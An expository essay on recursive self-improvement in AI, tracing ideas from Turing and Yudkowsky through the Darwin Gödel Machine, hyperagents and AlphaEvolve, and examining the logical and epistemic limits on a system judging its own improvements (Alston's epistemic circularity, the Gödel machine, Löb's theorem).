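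Magnus Vinding rejects the distinction between intelligence and tools. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), he asks in what sense cognitive abilities are not tools themselves. He thinks it is "tools all the way down", with the brain as one necessary tool among many and no special ingredient called intelligence behind them. He compares a single measure of intelligence to a country's GDP, which is informative and predicts a lot but depends on countless different things.

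The wrench example makes Chiang's position look more obvious than it is. Your arm is no stronger after you put a wrench down, but a woman who learned Arabic numerals as a child can multiply 23 by 14 in her head, without any external tool. If her numerals are only a tool, then so are her vocabulary and memory strategies, both of which help on IQ tests. Chiang would have to say that much of the IQ gain from schooling comes from better tools. But if everything is a tool, as Vinding says, we still need a way to describe the difference between two people who had the same lessons, one of whom learned twice as fast.

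As with schooling, whether better numerals make a person more intelligent depends partly on the definition. By Legg and Hutter's definition, they do if we count the numerals as part of her, but by Chollet's, they do only if they help her learn other things faster. Knowing place value makes it easier to learn long division, but it may not help her learn Italian.

Feedback between tools is real, but it doesn't have to lead to an explosion. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who regards groups of people working with computers as superhuman intelligences that already exist. Naam's example is Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers they use to design the next ones. Intel improved itself this way for decades, yet by 2010, when Naam was writing, its percentage growth was slowing. Vinding adds that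 even a company this large depends on the rest of the economy. If it had a million times as many programmers, it would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy.

Chiang is more optimistic. He thinks innovation is speeding up and will continue to speed up even if no machine can design its successor, because billions of people now have access to these tools. But this makes it hard to tell how much of the acceleration comes from better tools and how much from more people using them. If each researcher makes fewer discoveries than her predecessors, as Thorstad's figures suggest for several fields, growth in the number of researchers could hide the decline for a long time.

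## How machine self-improvement differs from education

People can improve their tools and methods, but nobody has yet redesigned the brain that uses them. A program should be easier to redesign, because its design is text that anyone with access can edit. Alan Turing and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing half a century apart, gave different answers about who should edit it.

### Turing's child machine

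Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He doubted it would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's mind to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If he was right, programmers could write the child program quite easily, and teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

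Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments, but he saw that they convey very little information. A teacher who can only reward or punish gives the pupil at most one yes-or-no answer at a time. Turing imagined a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no". The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. Identifying each letter from an alphabet of 26 takes four or five answers, so a child who knew no English would need about 127 answers for that line alone. The teacher therefore also needs a language for telling the machine things.

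Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be much good. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a remedy.

In Turing's proposal, a human teacher would add to what the machine knew, and a human experimenter would change its design. Turing did suggest a small step towards self-improvement, in which the machine might work out some of its own rules for reasoning, such as a rule against using a slow method when it knows a faster one.

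Turing also considered a puzzle about machines that change their own rules. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it seems that they can never change. He replied that the rules that change are "less pretentious" ones, and compared the situation to the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal thousands of laws while the procedure for passing them stays the same. Likewise, a learning program can rewrite much of itself without changing the more basic part that controls the rewriting.

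### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed giving the experimenter's job to the machine. He used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Its programmers would build the first version, which would then help them improve its design.

Yudkowsky acknowledged a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI's intelligence to help build that AI, because the AI has very little intelligence at first. A weak system can understand only small parts of itself, so it would have to begin with those, and the programmers would have to supply clear measures of success. He expected people to do nearly all the important work in the early stages.

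Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, an improver of roughly constant ability adds to a store of things that reinforce one another. Human culture works this way, because each piece of knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, while the brains that acquire it stay much the same. On this view, education is also weak self-improvement. In the strong kind, the additions also make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky warned that we can't use the history of culture to predict how fast strong self-improvement would go. It might be slower at first, because the improver starts out with little ability, and faster later.

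Even strong self-improvement can stop early. Suppose an AI improves its own memory, and the better memory lets it improve its planning. The AI might then be able to improve its memory again, but Yudkowsky points out that this second round needn't make a third possible. If the AI has redesigned only a few small parts of itself, the later effects will probably be small too.

He thought a machine might surpass people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. People did not evolve to write programs, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter, whereas an AI could have something like a sense of sight for code. Language models did become good at programming early, though they learned it largely from human-written code.

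### Five steps of the machine loop

Researchers have since built programs that redesign parts of themselves. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied to programs that write other programs. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes itself only if it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

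Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. A round goes like this:

1. *Propose a change.* The system picks an agent from its archive, and a language model reads the records of how that agent did on earlier tasks. It then suggests a new feature, such as a way to edit a few lines without replacing the whole file.
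2. *Apply it.* The agent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
3. *Test it.* The new agent tries ten programming tasks, then more if it does well.
4. *Keep it.* If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.
5. *Let the changed system make the next change.* The system picks an agent again, perhaps the new one, and that agent modifies itself.

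The first four steps resemble what a school does. A teacher notices that a boy can't add fractions, gives him extra lessons, tests him, and moves on once he has learned. Schools differ at the fifth step, because the boy doesn't take over the lessons the next day and use what he has learned about fractions to teach himself algebra better than the teacher could. Some pupils do become teachers, but this takes about twenty years.

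The table compares schooling with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with full recursive self-improvement, which nobody has built.

| | School | Darwin Gödel Machine | Full recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the improving | Teachers, with the pupil's effort | The agent, following a procedure that people wrote | The system |
| What changes | Knowledge, skills and methods | The program around the language model | Potentially any part, including how the system learns |
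| What stays fixed | The basic design of the brain | The language model, the tests and the way of choosing agents | Perhaps only the goals |
| What a successor can copy | Books and lesson plans, though each child has to learn their contents | The whole program, immediately | The whole system |
| How long a round takes | About 20 years for a pupil to become a teacher | About eight hours | Anything from seconds to decades, depending on the part |

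The figure of eight hours comes from a run that created 80 agents in about two weeks, working on two at a time.

Easy copying may distinguish machine self-improvement from education as much as speed does. If a teacher discovers a better way to explain fractions, other teachers have to hear about it, understand it and practise it, and their pupils still have to do the exercises. But when an agent acquires a better editing tool, all its descendants start with that tool. They inherit mistakes just as easily, which is one reason to keep older agents in the archive.

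It is less clear how much of a self-improving system could change. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts, such as its goals and the component that checks new versions, would have to stay the same across generations. A system that could rewrite its goals might end up working on a different problem, but if it couldn't rewrite the checker, later versions would keep the checker's mistakes.

### Catching up and going further

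Most pupils learn things that somebody already knows. Their teacher can explain a method, work through an example and correct their mistakes, so they can learn in an afternoon what took mathematicians centuries to discover. Recursive self-improvement can start this way, but eventually the system has to surpass what anyone has achieved, and then nobody can explain the next step to it. It has to try things and see which score higher, and a score gives it much less information than an explanation would. Turing made the same point about teaching with rewards.

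Rapid early progress can therefore be misleading. Suppose the best existing program scores 90 on some test, and a new one rises from 50 to 85 in a month. The new program may have improved by adopting methods the best one already used. If so, we can infer little from that month about how long it would take to get from 90 to 95, where there is no better program to copy.

Training one model on the output of a stronger one is much like education. In Sunehag's chess example, researchers trained a neural network on the values that a chess engine gave to different moves by searching through the positions that might follow. The network learned to play strongly without any search of its own. This kind of training improves the network, but a network that copies its teacher's judgements perfectly will only be as good as its teacher.

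A system can get further if it can teach itself. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested moves in Go, and a search that used these suggestions usually found better ones. The network then learned from the results of the search, which made the next search stronger. A person does something similar when she solves a problem slowly on paper and afterwards recognises the solution at a glance. But this only works with a reliable way to turn extra thinking into better answers, which the rules of Go provided. AlphaGo Zero also did not change its own learning algorithm, which humans had written.

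Some schoolchildren surpass their teachers, and a doctoral student is supposed to discover something her supervisor doesn't know. But a school that brings every pupil up to the level of its teachers has been a great success, whereas a self-improving system that only reaches the level of existing systems hasn't yet done what Good predicted.

### Results of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench tasks require changes to real software projects written in Python, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. In a separate run on Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

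The improved agents had better tools for viewing and editing files. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best one. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, was the same throughout. In Chiang's comparison of tools with strength, the agent had made itself better tools but had not become stronger.

The improved agent also outperformed the original when run with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks tried, and the improved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the improvement was smaller, from 23% to 33%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, though it had not been developed on those tasks. The gain therefore wasn't limited to one test, but all the tests were about programming.

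Two further experiments show which parts of the loop mattered. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so the fifth step was missing. Scores rose initially, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements as well as at ordinary programming. In the second, the researchers removed the archive, so each agent had to build on the latest working version. A bad change then made later progress harder. With the archive, the system could try several routes, and the best agent's ancestors included two that did worse than their parents.

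This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, but it doesn't show that the gain stayed at 1 or above. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept making progress. On SWE-bench, the system's best agent roughly matched the best openly available human-designed agent but fell short of the best private ones, so it was still mainly catching up. On Polyglot, it did much better than Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed over more than a year, but Aider is only one competitor.

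### Improving the improver

Programming suits self-improvement unusually well, because an agent that gets better at writing code may also get better at rewriting its own. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) contrast this with poetry, since an agent that writes better poems needn't be any better at changing its own program.

Another limitation of the original Darwin Gödel Machine is that people wrote the procedure for deciding what an agent should change next, and the agents can't alter it. A second program could improve the procedure, but that program would be fixed, and so would a third that improved the second. To avoid this regress, Zhang and colleagues combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into a single program, called a hyperagent, which can edit all of its own code, including the code that does the editing. The old version writes the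 new one, so this isn't circular.

They tried it on tasks outside programming. In one, an agent read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In another, it wrote reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated robot's performance so that the robot can learn. The agents practised by designing rewards for walking forward, and were then tested on designing rewards for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives typical scores on tasks the agents hadn't practised.

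| | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents that can't change how they improve | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The hyperagents didn't do significantly better than the version people adapted for each task. But nobody had to adapt the hyperagents, and those that could change how they made improvements did much better than those that couldn't. In programming, the hyperagents did about as well as the original system, with their score on Polyglot rising from 8.4% to 26.7%.

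Zhang and colleagues tested the ability to improve agents separately from the ability to do tasks. They took hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots and had them produce agents that could mark solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The part of the hyperagent that makes improvements could no longer change itself, and it had fifty attempts. With the same number of attempts, the original improver typically achieved nothing, and improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved very little. The practised hyperagents produced much better markers. A further check showed that nearly all of this advantage came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that does the task.

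The hyperagents had learned useful ways to improve programs, such as keeping records of earlier results and remembering what they had tried. This seems to be the machine equivalent of learning how to learn, and it carried over to a new subject, unlike the working-memory training that psychologists tried on people. A possible weakness is that the starting agent for marking mathematics also scored zero because of its format, so an improver that had dealt with this problem before would have had a head start. It would be useful to repeat the experiment from an agent that could already give valid answers.

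Zhang and colleagues used fixed sets of tasks, fixed tests and language models that the agents couldn't change, and they write that their results don't yet establish improvement that accelerates itself or continues without limit. They have evidence that a hyperagent can get better at improving several kinds of programs, but we don't know whether each such improvement would make the next one easier.

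Other successors change different parts of the loop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the system chooses which agents to develop further. It uses a measure based on clades, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, which is sensible because the agent with the best score may not produce the best successors. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a software problem, without waiting for a separate round of testing. Both extend work on coding agents, so they are weaker evidence about improvement in general than the hyperagents are.

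### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving the language model itself. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model writes variants of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores them. The next round starts from the high-scoring programs.

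Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports tests on more than fifty open problems in mathematics. In about 75% of cases the system rediscovered the best solution the company knew of, and in 20% it found a better one. For example, it found a way to arrange 593 spheres around a central sphere in eleven dimensions so that all of them touch it, more than anyone had managed before. A good student also rediscovers known solutions, but recursive self-improvement would need the system to find better ones, as it did in the 20%.

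AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models and helped speed up their training. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that part of the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind, which reported these figures, also says that optimising such code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

The loop is closed here, but the gain is small. If training takes 100 days, the improvement saves one. A calculation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saves 1% of the total, the calculation originally took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. To halve the training time in steps of 1%, AlphaEvolve would need 69 such improvements, in many different parts of the process. Faster training by itself gives the company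 the same model sooner or more cheaply. To get a better model, people have to use the savings, for example to train a larger model or run more experiments.

AlphaEvolve works on a broader range of tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. They include mathematics, chip design and the scheduling of data centres, where one of its discoveries recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. But each discovery solves one problem, and finding an arrangement of spheres doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at mathematics. AlphaEvolve also needs problems whose solutions a computer can check. To use it for the general improvement that Good had in mind, somebody would have to devise a way to score intelligence.

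### AI doing AI research

AI companies now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones. Yampolskiy calls improvement indirect when people and programs improve AI together, and direct when the system is responsible for every change. The distinction matters because a company can make fast progress with its own AI even if the AI would make no progress alone.

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebases, and that the time people spent reviewing the code had become a new bottleneck.

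The share of code that an AI writes doesn't show how much it speeds up research. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time in a research project, and an AI does all of it instantly. If the tasks must be done in sequence, the project goes only a third faster, and less than that if people spend longer reviewing. The remaining tasks may also be harder to hand over, because there is usually a way to test whether code works but not whether an answer to an open research question is good.

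We also can't tell from the amount of code whether the feedback would sustain itself. To know that, we would need to measure how much each model improves the research that produces the next one, with the number of people and computers held constant. Sunehag describes a pattern in which a new method develops slowly, brings rapid progress as its use spreads, and then yields less as its opportunities are used up. A new way of working may then speed up progress again. Coding agents could be at any of these stages.

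### Goals, tests and computing power

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper includes a rough scale for comparing human and machine contributions. At the first stage, an AI helps no more than an ordinary compiler. At the second, it can improve a few of its own components, but too slowly to speed up the project much. At the third, it may do a significant part of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives almost all progress. At the fourth, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. A company whose AI writes most of its code seems to be around the third stage, though parts of the programming may be at the fourth or beyond.

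People still choose the goals. AlphaEvolve's users write a description of the problem and a simple program to start from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months adjusting their instructions, and often discovered what they should have asked for only when they saw the first results. The hyperagents could change almost everything about how they worked, but they couldn't change their task, which was to predict the fate of papers.

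People also supply most of the tests. In the main experiments with hyperagents, the researchers fixed both the scoring and the rule for choosing which agents to develop. Companies that train large models get some of their tests from professionals, who turn their expertise into exercises and ways of marking them. Sunehag cites a report by Scale AI, which supplies training data, that nearly half of its new projects for training models in early 2026 involved such exercises. This part of AI development is still much like school, in that experts set the exercises and decide how to mark them, though the model does the exercises millions of times.

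The results of one round can become teaching material for the next. Sunehag reports that people and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits, or saved sets of changes, on the programming site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of this code will help train later models, and people's reviews help determine which code is kept. But the amount of good code may not have grown as much, and a model trained on its predecessors' accepted work still learns partly from the people who accepted it.

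Computing power comes from outside as well. Zhang and colleagues had to pay for two weeks of calls to a commercial language model for each SWE-bench run, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had no way to earn money for more. Yampolskiy argues that getting more of the same kind of memory isn't recursive self-improvement, though inventing a faster kind might be. AlphaEvolve did something a little like this when it removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and Google included the change in a forthcoming version. But engineers had to design the rest of the chip, and a factory has to make it before any model can run on it.

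## How a system can tell that it has become more intelligent

As long as people write the tests, as they did for the hyperagents, it doesn't matter how a program rates itself. A system that took over the whole loop would also have to do the scoring. The test would then be circular, because the system would be choosing its improvements with the same judgement it was trying to improve.

The rarer real improvements are, the more accurately a system has to judge its changes. Suppose half of the changes it tries would help, the other half would do equal harm, and it judges each one correctly 60% of the time. Then 60% of the changes it keeps are good, so it improves overall. But most changes to a complicated program make it worse. If only one change in ten would help, then out of 1,000 the system keeps 60 of the 100 good ones and 360 of the 900 bad ones, so it gets worse. It would have to be right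 90% of the time to break even. Good changes probably get rarer as a system improves, so a level of accuracy that was sufficient at the start may later be too low.

### Using a faculty to vouch for itself

Philosophers know this problem in humans as "epistemic circularity", a term from William Alston. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

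Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how we could show that our senses are reliable. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, he can go and look. He could check thousands of such beliefs this way and perhaps find that 97% were true, but he would be using his own senses for every check. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs.

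This argument is circular in an unusual way. Its premises are about goldfinches and trees, and none of them states that the senses are reliable, but nobody could accept them without already trusting the senses, at least in practice. Alston thinks memory, introspection and reasoning probably have the same problem.

Alston doesn't think this ruins the argument. If seeing a goldfinch in normal conditions is enough to justify believing that it's there, without first proving that eyes are reliable, then the premises are justified and the conclusion can be too. But the argument can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts the senses. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston was less comfortable with this, because a fortune-teller could likewise say that if her crystal ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. The argument therefore doesn't give us a way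 to tell whether a source is reliable, like eyes, or unreliable, like a crystal ball.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne illustrates the fault. Roxanne trusts her car's petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time she looks at the gauge, she notes its reading and how full the tank is, which she knows only from the gauge. After a hundred perfect matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Most people feel that she has learned nothing, since a broken gauge would have produced the same matches.

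A program that grades its successor against its own answers will mark correct answers wrong whenever its own are mistaken. If it has 7 × 8 stored as 54, it will mark the successor wrong for answering 56.

The goldfinch case is better than Roxanne's because the second look could have contradicted the first. If eyesight went wrong at random, Alston would often see something other than a goldfinch when he got to the window, and we would soon notice the contradictions. Agreement between many observations is therefore evidence against random error, but not against an error that comes out the same way every time. A judge who is right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes, can reach about 98% by judging the same question 101 times and taking the majority. If she always makes the same mistake about the same question, her accuracy stays at 60%.

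Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, draws a similar line. It is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to trust a witness solely because he says he is trustworthy. But if the witness gives a long and detailed account, we can reasonably judge his reliability from it, provided we do so critically, because he has had many chances to contradict himself. Barnett (2014), in *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?*, defends a qualified version of the claim that nothing is especially wrong with asking a questionable source about itself, because the mistake is to rely on such a source at all.

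A system can safely rely on its own judgement when there is no particular reason to doubt it and a mistake would probably show up in some other way, such as a conflict with a calculation or stored record, or a program crash. Once somebody has found a fault in that judgement, the system can't restore confidence in it by consulting it again.

### Whether a system has to understand itself

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to think that a mind could never understand itself well enough to redesign itself. He argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than what it classifies, and he counted nearly everything a mind does as classification, from telling two sensations apart to forming abstract concepts. The blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020), on Man Without Qualities, quotes him as calling the idea of the mind explaining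 itself "a logical contradiction".

In a simple version of the argument, a machine that sorts objects differing in ten yes-or-no ways needs at least ten switches to record the result, plus parts that inspect the objects and set the switches. To record the positions of all its own switches, it would need that many switches again, and then more to record those. No machine can contain a complete, up-to-date record of its own state and still have parts left to do the recording.

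But an improver needs a description of the design, which can be much shorter than the thing itself. One sentence can describe a wall of a million identical bricks. A program can even contain a complete description of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a one-line program that prints its own code. The program stores a template of itself and prints the template with a copy of the template inserted, much as von Neumann's machine used its instructions twice.

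Having a description isn't the same as understanding it, since a biologist can print out the whole genome of a yeast cell without knowing what every gene does. Hayek allowed for a partial understanding, which the chapter *Beyond Complexity* (2011) refers to by his phrase "explanation of the principle". For example, a botanist can explain why trees branch without being able to predict where each leaf on a particular oak will grow. A designer may need only this partial understanding.

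People credit the physicist Emerson Pugh with a neater version of Hayek's thought: if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. His son George Pugh published the remark in 1977. The reply to Yampolskiy's squirrel applies here too, since improving something doesn't require anyone to understand all of it at once. Engineers keep improving airliners, though probably no engineer understands every part of one.

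An improver may not need to understand even the part it changes. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Before then, doctors could see that patients' headaches went away. Evolution and gradient descent also rely on trial. Hayek and Pugh therefore don't show that self-improvement is impossible. But the less a designer understands a change, the more she has to rely on testing it.

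### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first proposed in 2003, avoids testing altogether by requiring a proof. It would work like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and what counts as reward.
2. While that program runs, another part of the machine searches for proofs. It looks for a proof that making one specific rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
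3. If it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite. This can change any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.
4. The rewritten machine carries on from there.

Without the comparison with further searching, the machine might accept a small improvement today that rules out a much larger one next week. Because the proof must account for what the machine could do later, the same kind of proof covers both better performance at the task and better ways of improving.

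This is a good answer to the circular test because checking a proof is mechanical. Two machines with the same axioms would accept the same proofs even if one were much more intelligent, so the standard doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence.

But a proof is reliable only if its axioms are true. If the designers wrote an axiom that the battery lasts ten hours when it lasts two, the machine could prove that a disastrous rewrite is a good idea. It would also miss most useful changes. It might prove that a new sorting routine produces the same list in fewer steps, but it could hardly prove that a new way of learning will do better on next year's problems, because that depends on facts that aren't in the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power the machine might have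 to pass up some improvements. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Relying on proofs causes a further difficulty when a machine tries to build a successor that reasons as it does. A machine that acts only if it can prove that the action is safe might try to build a successor that has the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The obvious argument for building it is that the successor will do only what it can prove to be safe, and whatever it can prove is true.

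The machine can't prove that last clause. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A system that accepted this principle for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that the moon is made of cheese.

1. Let S be the sentence "If the system can prove S, then the moon is made of cheese." Logicians have a way to construct sentences that refer to themselves like this.
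2. If the system could prove S, it could also prove that it had proved S. Putting the two together, it could prove that the moon is made of cheese.
3. The system accepts that whatever it can prove is true. So if it can prove S, the moon is made of cheese.
4. But that is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
5. From steps 3 and 4, the moon is made of cheese.

A system that fully trusts its own proofs can therefore prove anything at all. This means the machine can approve a successor's action in advance only if it has already proved that very action safe. It would have to do all of the successor's thinking itself, which would make the successor pointless. The LessWrong wiki entry *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent produces similar or slightly better versions of itself, one after another, like tiles.

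One way around this problem is to give the first machine stronger axioms than its successor, including the statement that the successor's axioms are sound. The first machine can then trust the second. But each machine needs weaker axioms than the one before it, so ten levels of axioms are enough for only ten machines.

Designers could also keep part of the system fixed. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that reprograms itself as it learns but can't rewrite the part that manages its motivations. Because that part never changes, the system doesn't need to prove anything about a new version of it, but any mistake the designers made in it will be permanent.

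The most natural response is to stop requiring certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. The paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value.

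People also manage without proof. For example, the head of a laboratory can hire someone cleverer than herself based on references and past work. Löb's theorem rules out a certain kind of guarantee, but it doesn't prevent a system from improving.

The guarantee was worth wanting because small risks add up. If a system is 99.9% sure that each change is harmless and makes 1,000 of them, the chance that all of them are harmless is only about 37%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a system that accepts changes only within a fixed error budget. A simple budget could allow a 2.5% risk of error on the first change, 1.25% on the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Each change would then need much stronger evidence than the last. By the tenth, the system could accept only about one chance in 20,000 of being wrong. The proposed system also keeps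 its underlying model frozen, so the approval step can only select among things the model could already do.

### When checking is easier than producing

A judge can sometimes be less able than whoever it is judging, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, you could divide it by each prime number in turn, and you would fail 22 times before reaching 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. If someone gives you 83 and 97, you can confirm the answer with a single multiplication.

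The difference grows quickly with larger numbers. For the product of two ten-digit primes, the same method takes more than 50 million divisions, while checking still takes one multiplication. Faster methods exist, but for the 600-digit numbers used in encryption, no known method would find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, though a laptop can check a proposed answer almost instantly. Given enough time, a child who knows long multiplication could check it too, even if the answer came from a machine far more intelligent than any person.

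The circular test is harmless when checking a solution is easier than finding one, because a system can then propose things well beyond its present understanding and still tell which of them work. The Gödel machine relies on this, since proofs are usually far easier to check than to find.

The advantage disappears when no evidence that would settle the matter is short enough to check. If a chess program reports a checkmate in two moves, you can verify it by going through the possible replies. If it rates a quiet pawn move as the best on the board, you may be unable to confirm this without searching about as deeply as the program did. Finding faults can be just as hard. Spotting spelling mistakes in a novel is easier than writing it, but an editor may need nearly as much talent as the novelist to say what is wrong with the ending.

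The claim that a new version is more intelligent is closer to the claim about the pawn, because no single answer could prove it. Someone has to give the new version unfamiliar things to learn and wait to see how well it learns them.

### Language models that check their own work

The gap between generating and verifying answers determines how much a language model can gain from its own output. If a model answers a certain type of question correctly 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one right answer. Selecting from those attempts with a perfect checker would raise the model's score from 30% to 97% without any new knowledge, while a checker no better than chance would leave it at 30%.

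*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals a model can use after training. Some come from the model itself, such as its confidence or whether several of its answers agree, and others come from tools, its surroundings or users. The survey also covers methods that treat the model's most common answer as correct and train the model on it.

This works if the right answer is the most common one. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make it more likely to pick the wrong one, and training on the result makes the error more frequent. Repeated attempts cancel out random mistakes but not systematic ones like this.

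Evidence reviewed by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggests that models have judged their own reasoning poorly. In a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, models with no outside feedback failed to correct their reasoning and often made their answers worse. Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, stopped improving answers after a few rounds. A 2025 study of models that reason at length found that mistaken reflection sometimes strengthened a false belief. Models also favour their own writing. They can recognise it better than chance, and those that recognise it better tend to rate it more highly.

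However, a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting whether their own answers were right. Several of the discouraging results show that self-checking was unreliable in models that are now at least two years old, but they don't show that it has to be unreliable.

Training each model in a series on the previous one's output can make the models worse. Rare words and unusual facts turn up less often in each generation and eventually vanish, a process researchers call model collapse. AlphaGo Zero trained on games against itself but avoided this because the rules of Go determined who had won each game, regardless of how the program rated its own moves.

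### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think self-improving language models may stall for a deeper reason. They propose that a system can't keep improving itself without outside help if it is below an "introspection threshold", which is analogous to von Neumann's threshold of complexity.

By introspection they mean something quite technical. A program gets hold of its own code and simulates it for a limited number of steps, T. It then evaluates the result and modifies the code. They write this as

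M ∘ V ∘ f_T,

where f_T is the simulation, V the evaluation and M the modification, applied in that order. The output is new code, which can do the same again. A theorem proved by the logician Stephen Kleene in 1938 guarantees that a program like this exists, provided that each stage is certain to finish. That is why the simulation has a time limit. Their conjecture is that, in this formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first version is built this way.

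They find no good evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold. The studies they review have conflicting results on how much a model can know about itself. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, as if the first had some private access. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on grammar and found no such advantage.

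One unconvincing argument is that a model can describe its own weights (the adjustable numbers set in training) only approximately, and that the errors would build up over many rounds. But the weights are a file on a computer, and a program with access to the file can copy it exactly. It is harder to know what each of several billion numbers contributes. A stronger argument is that no deployed model is known to have both access to its own weights and control over them.

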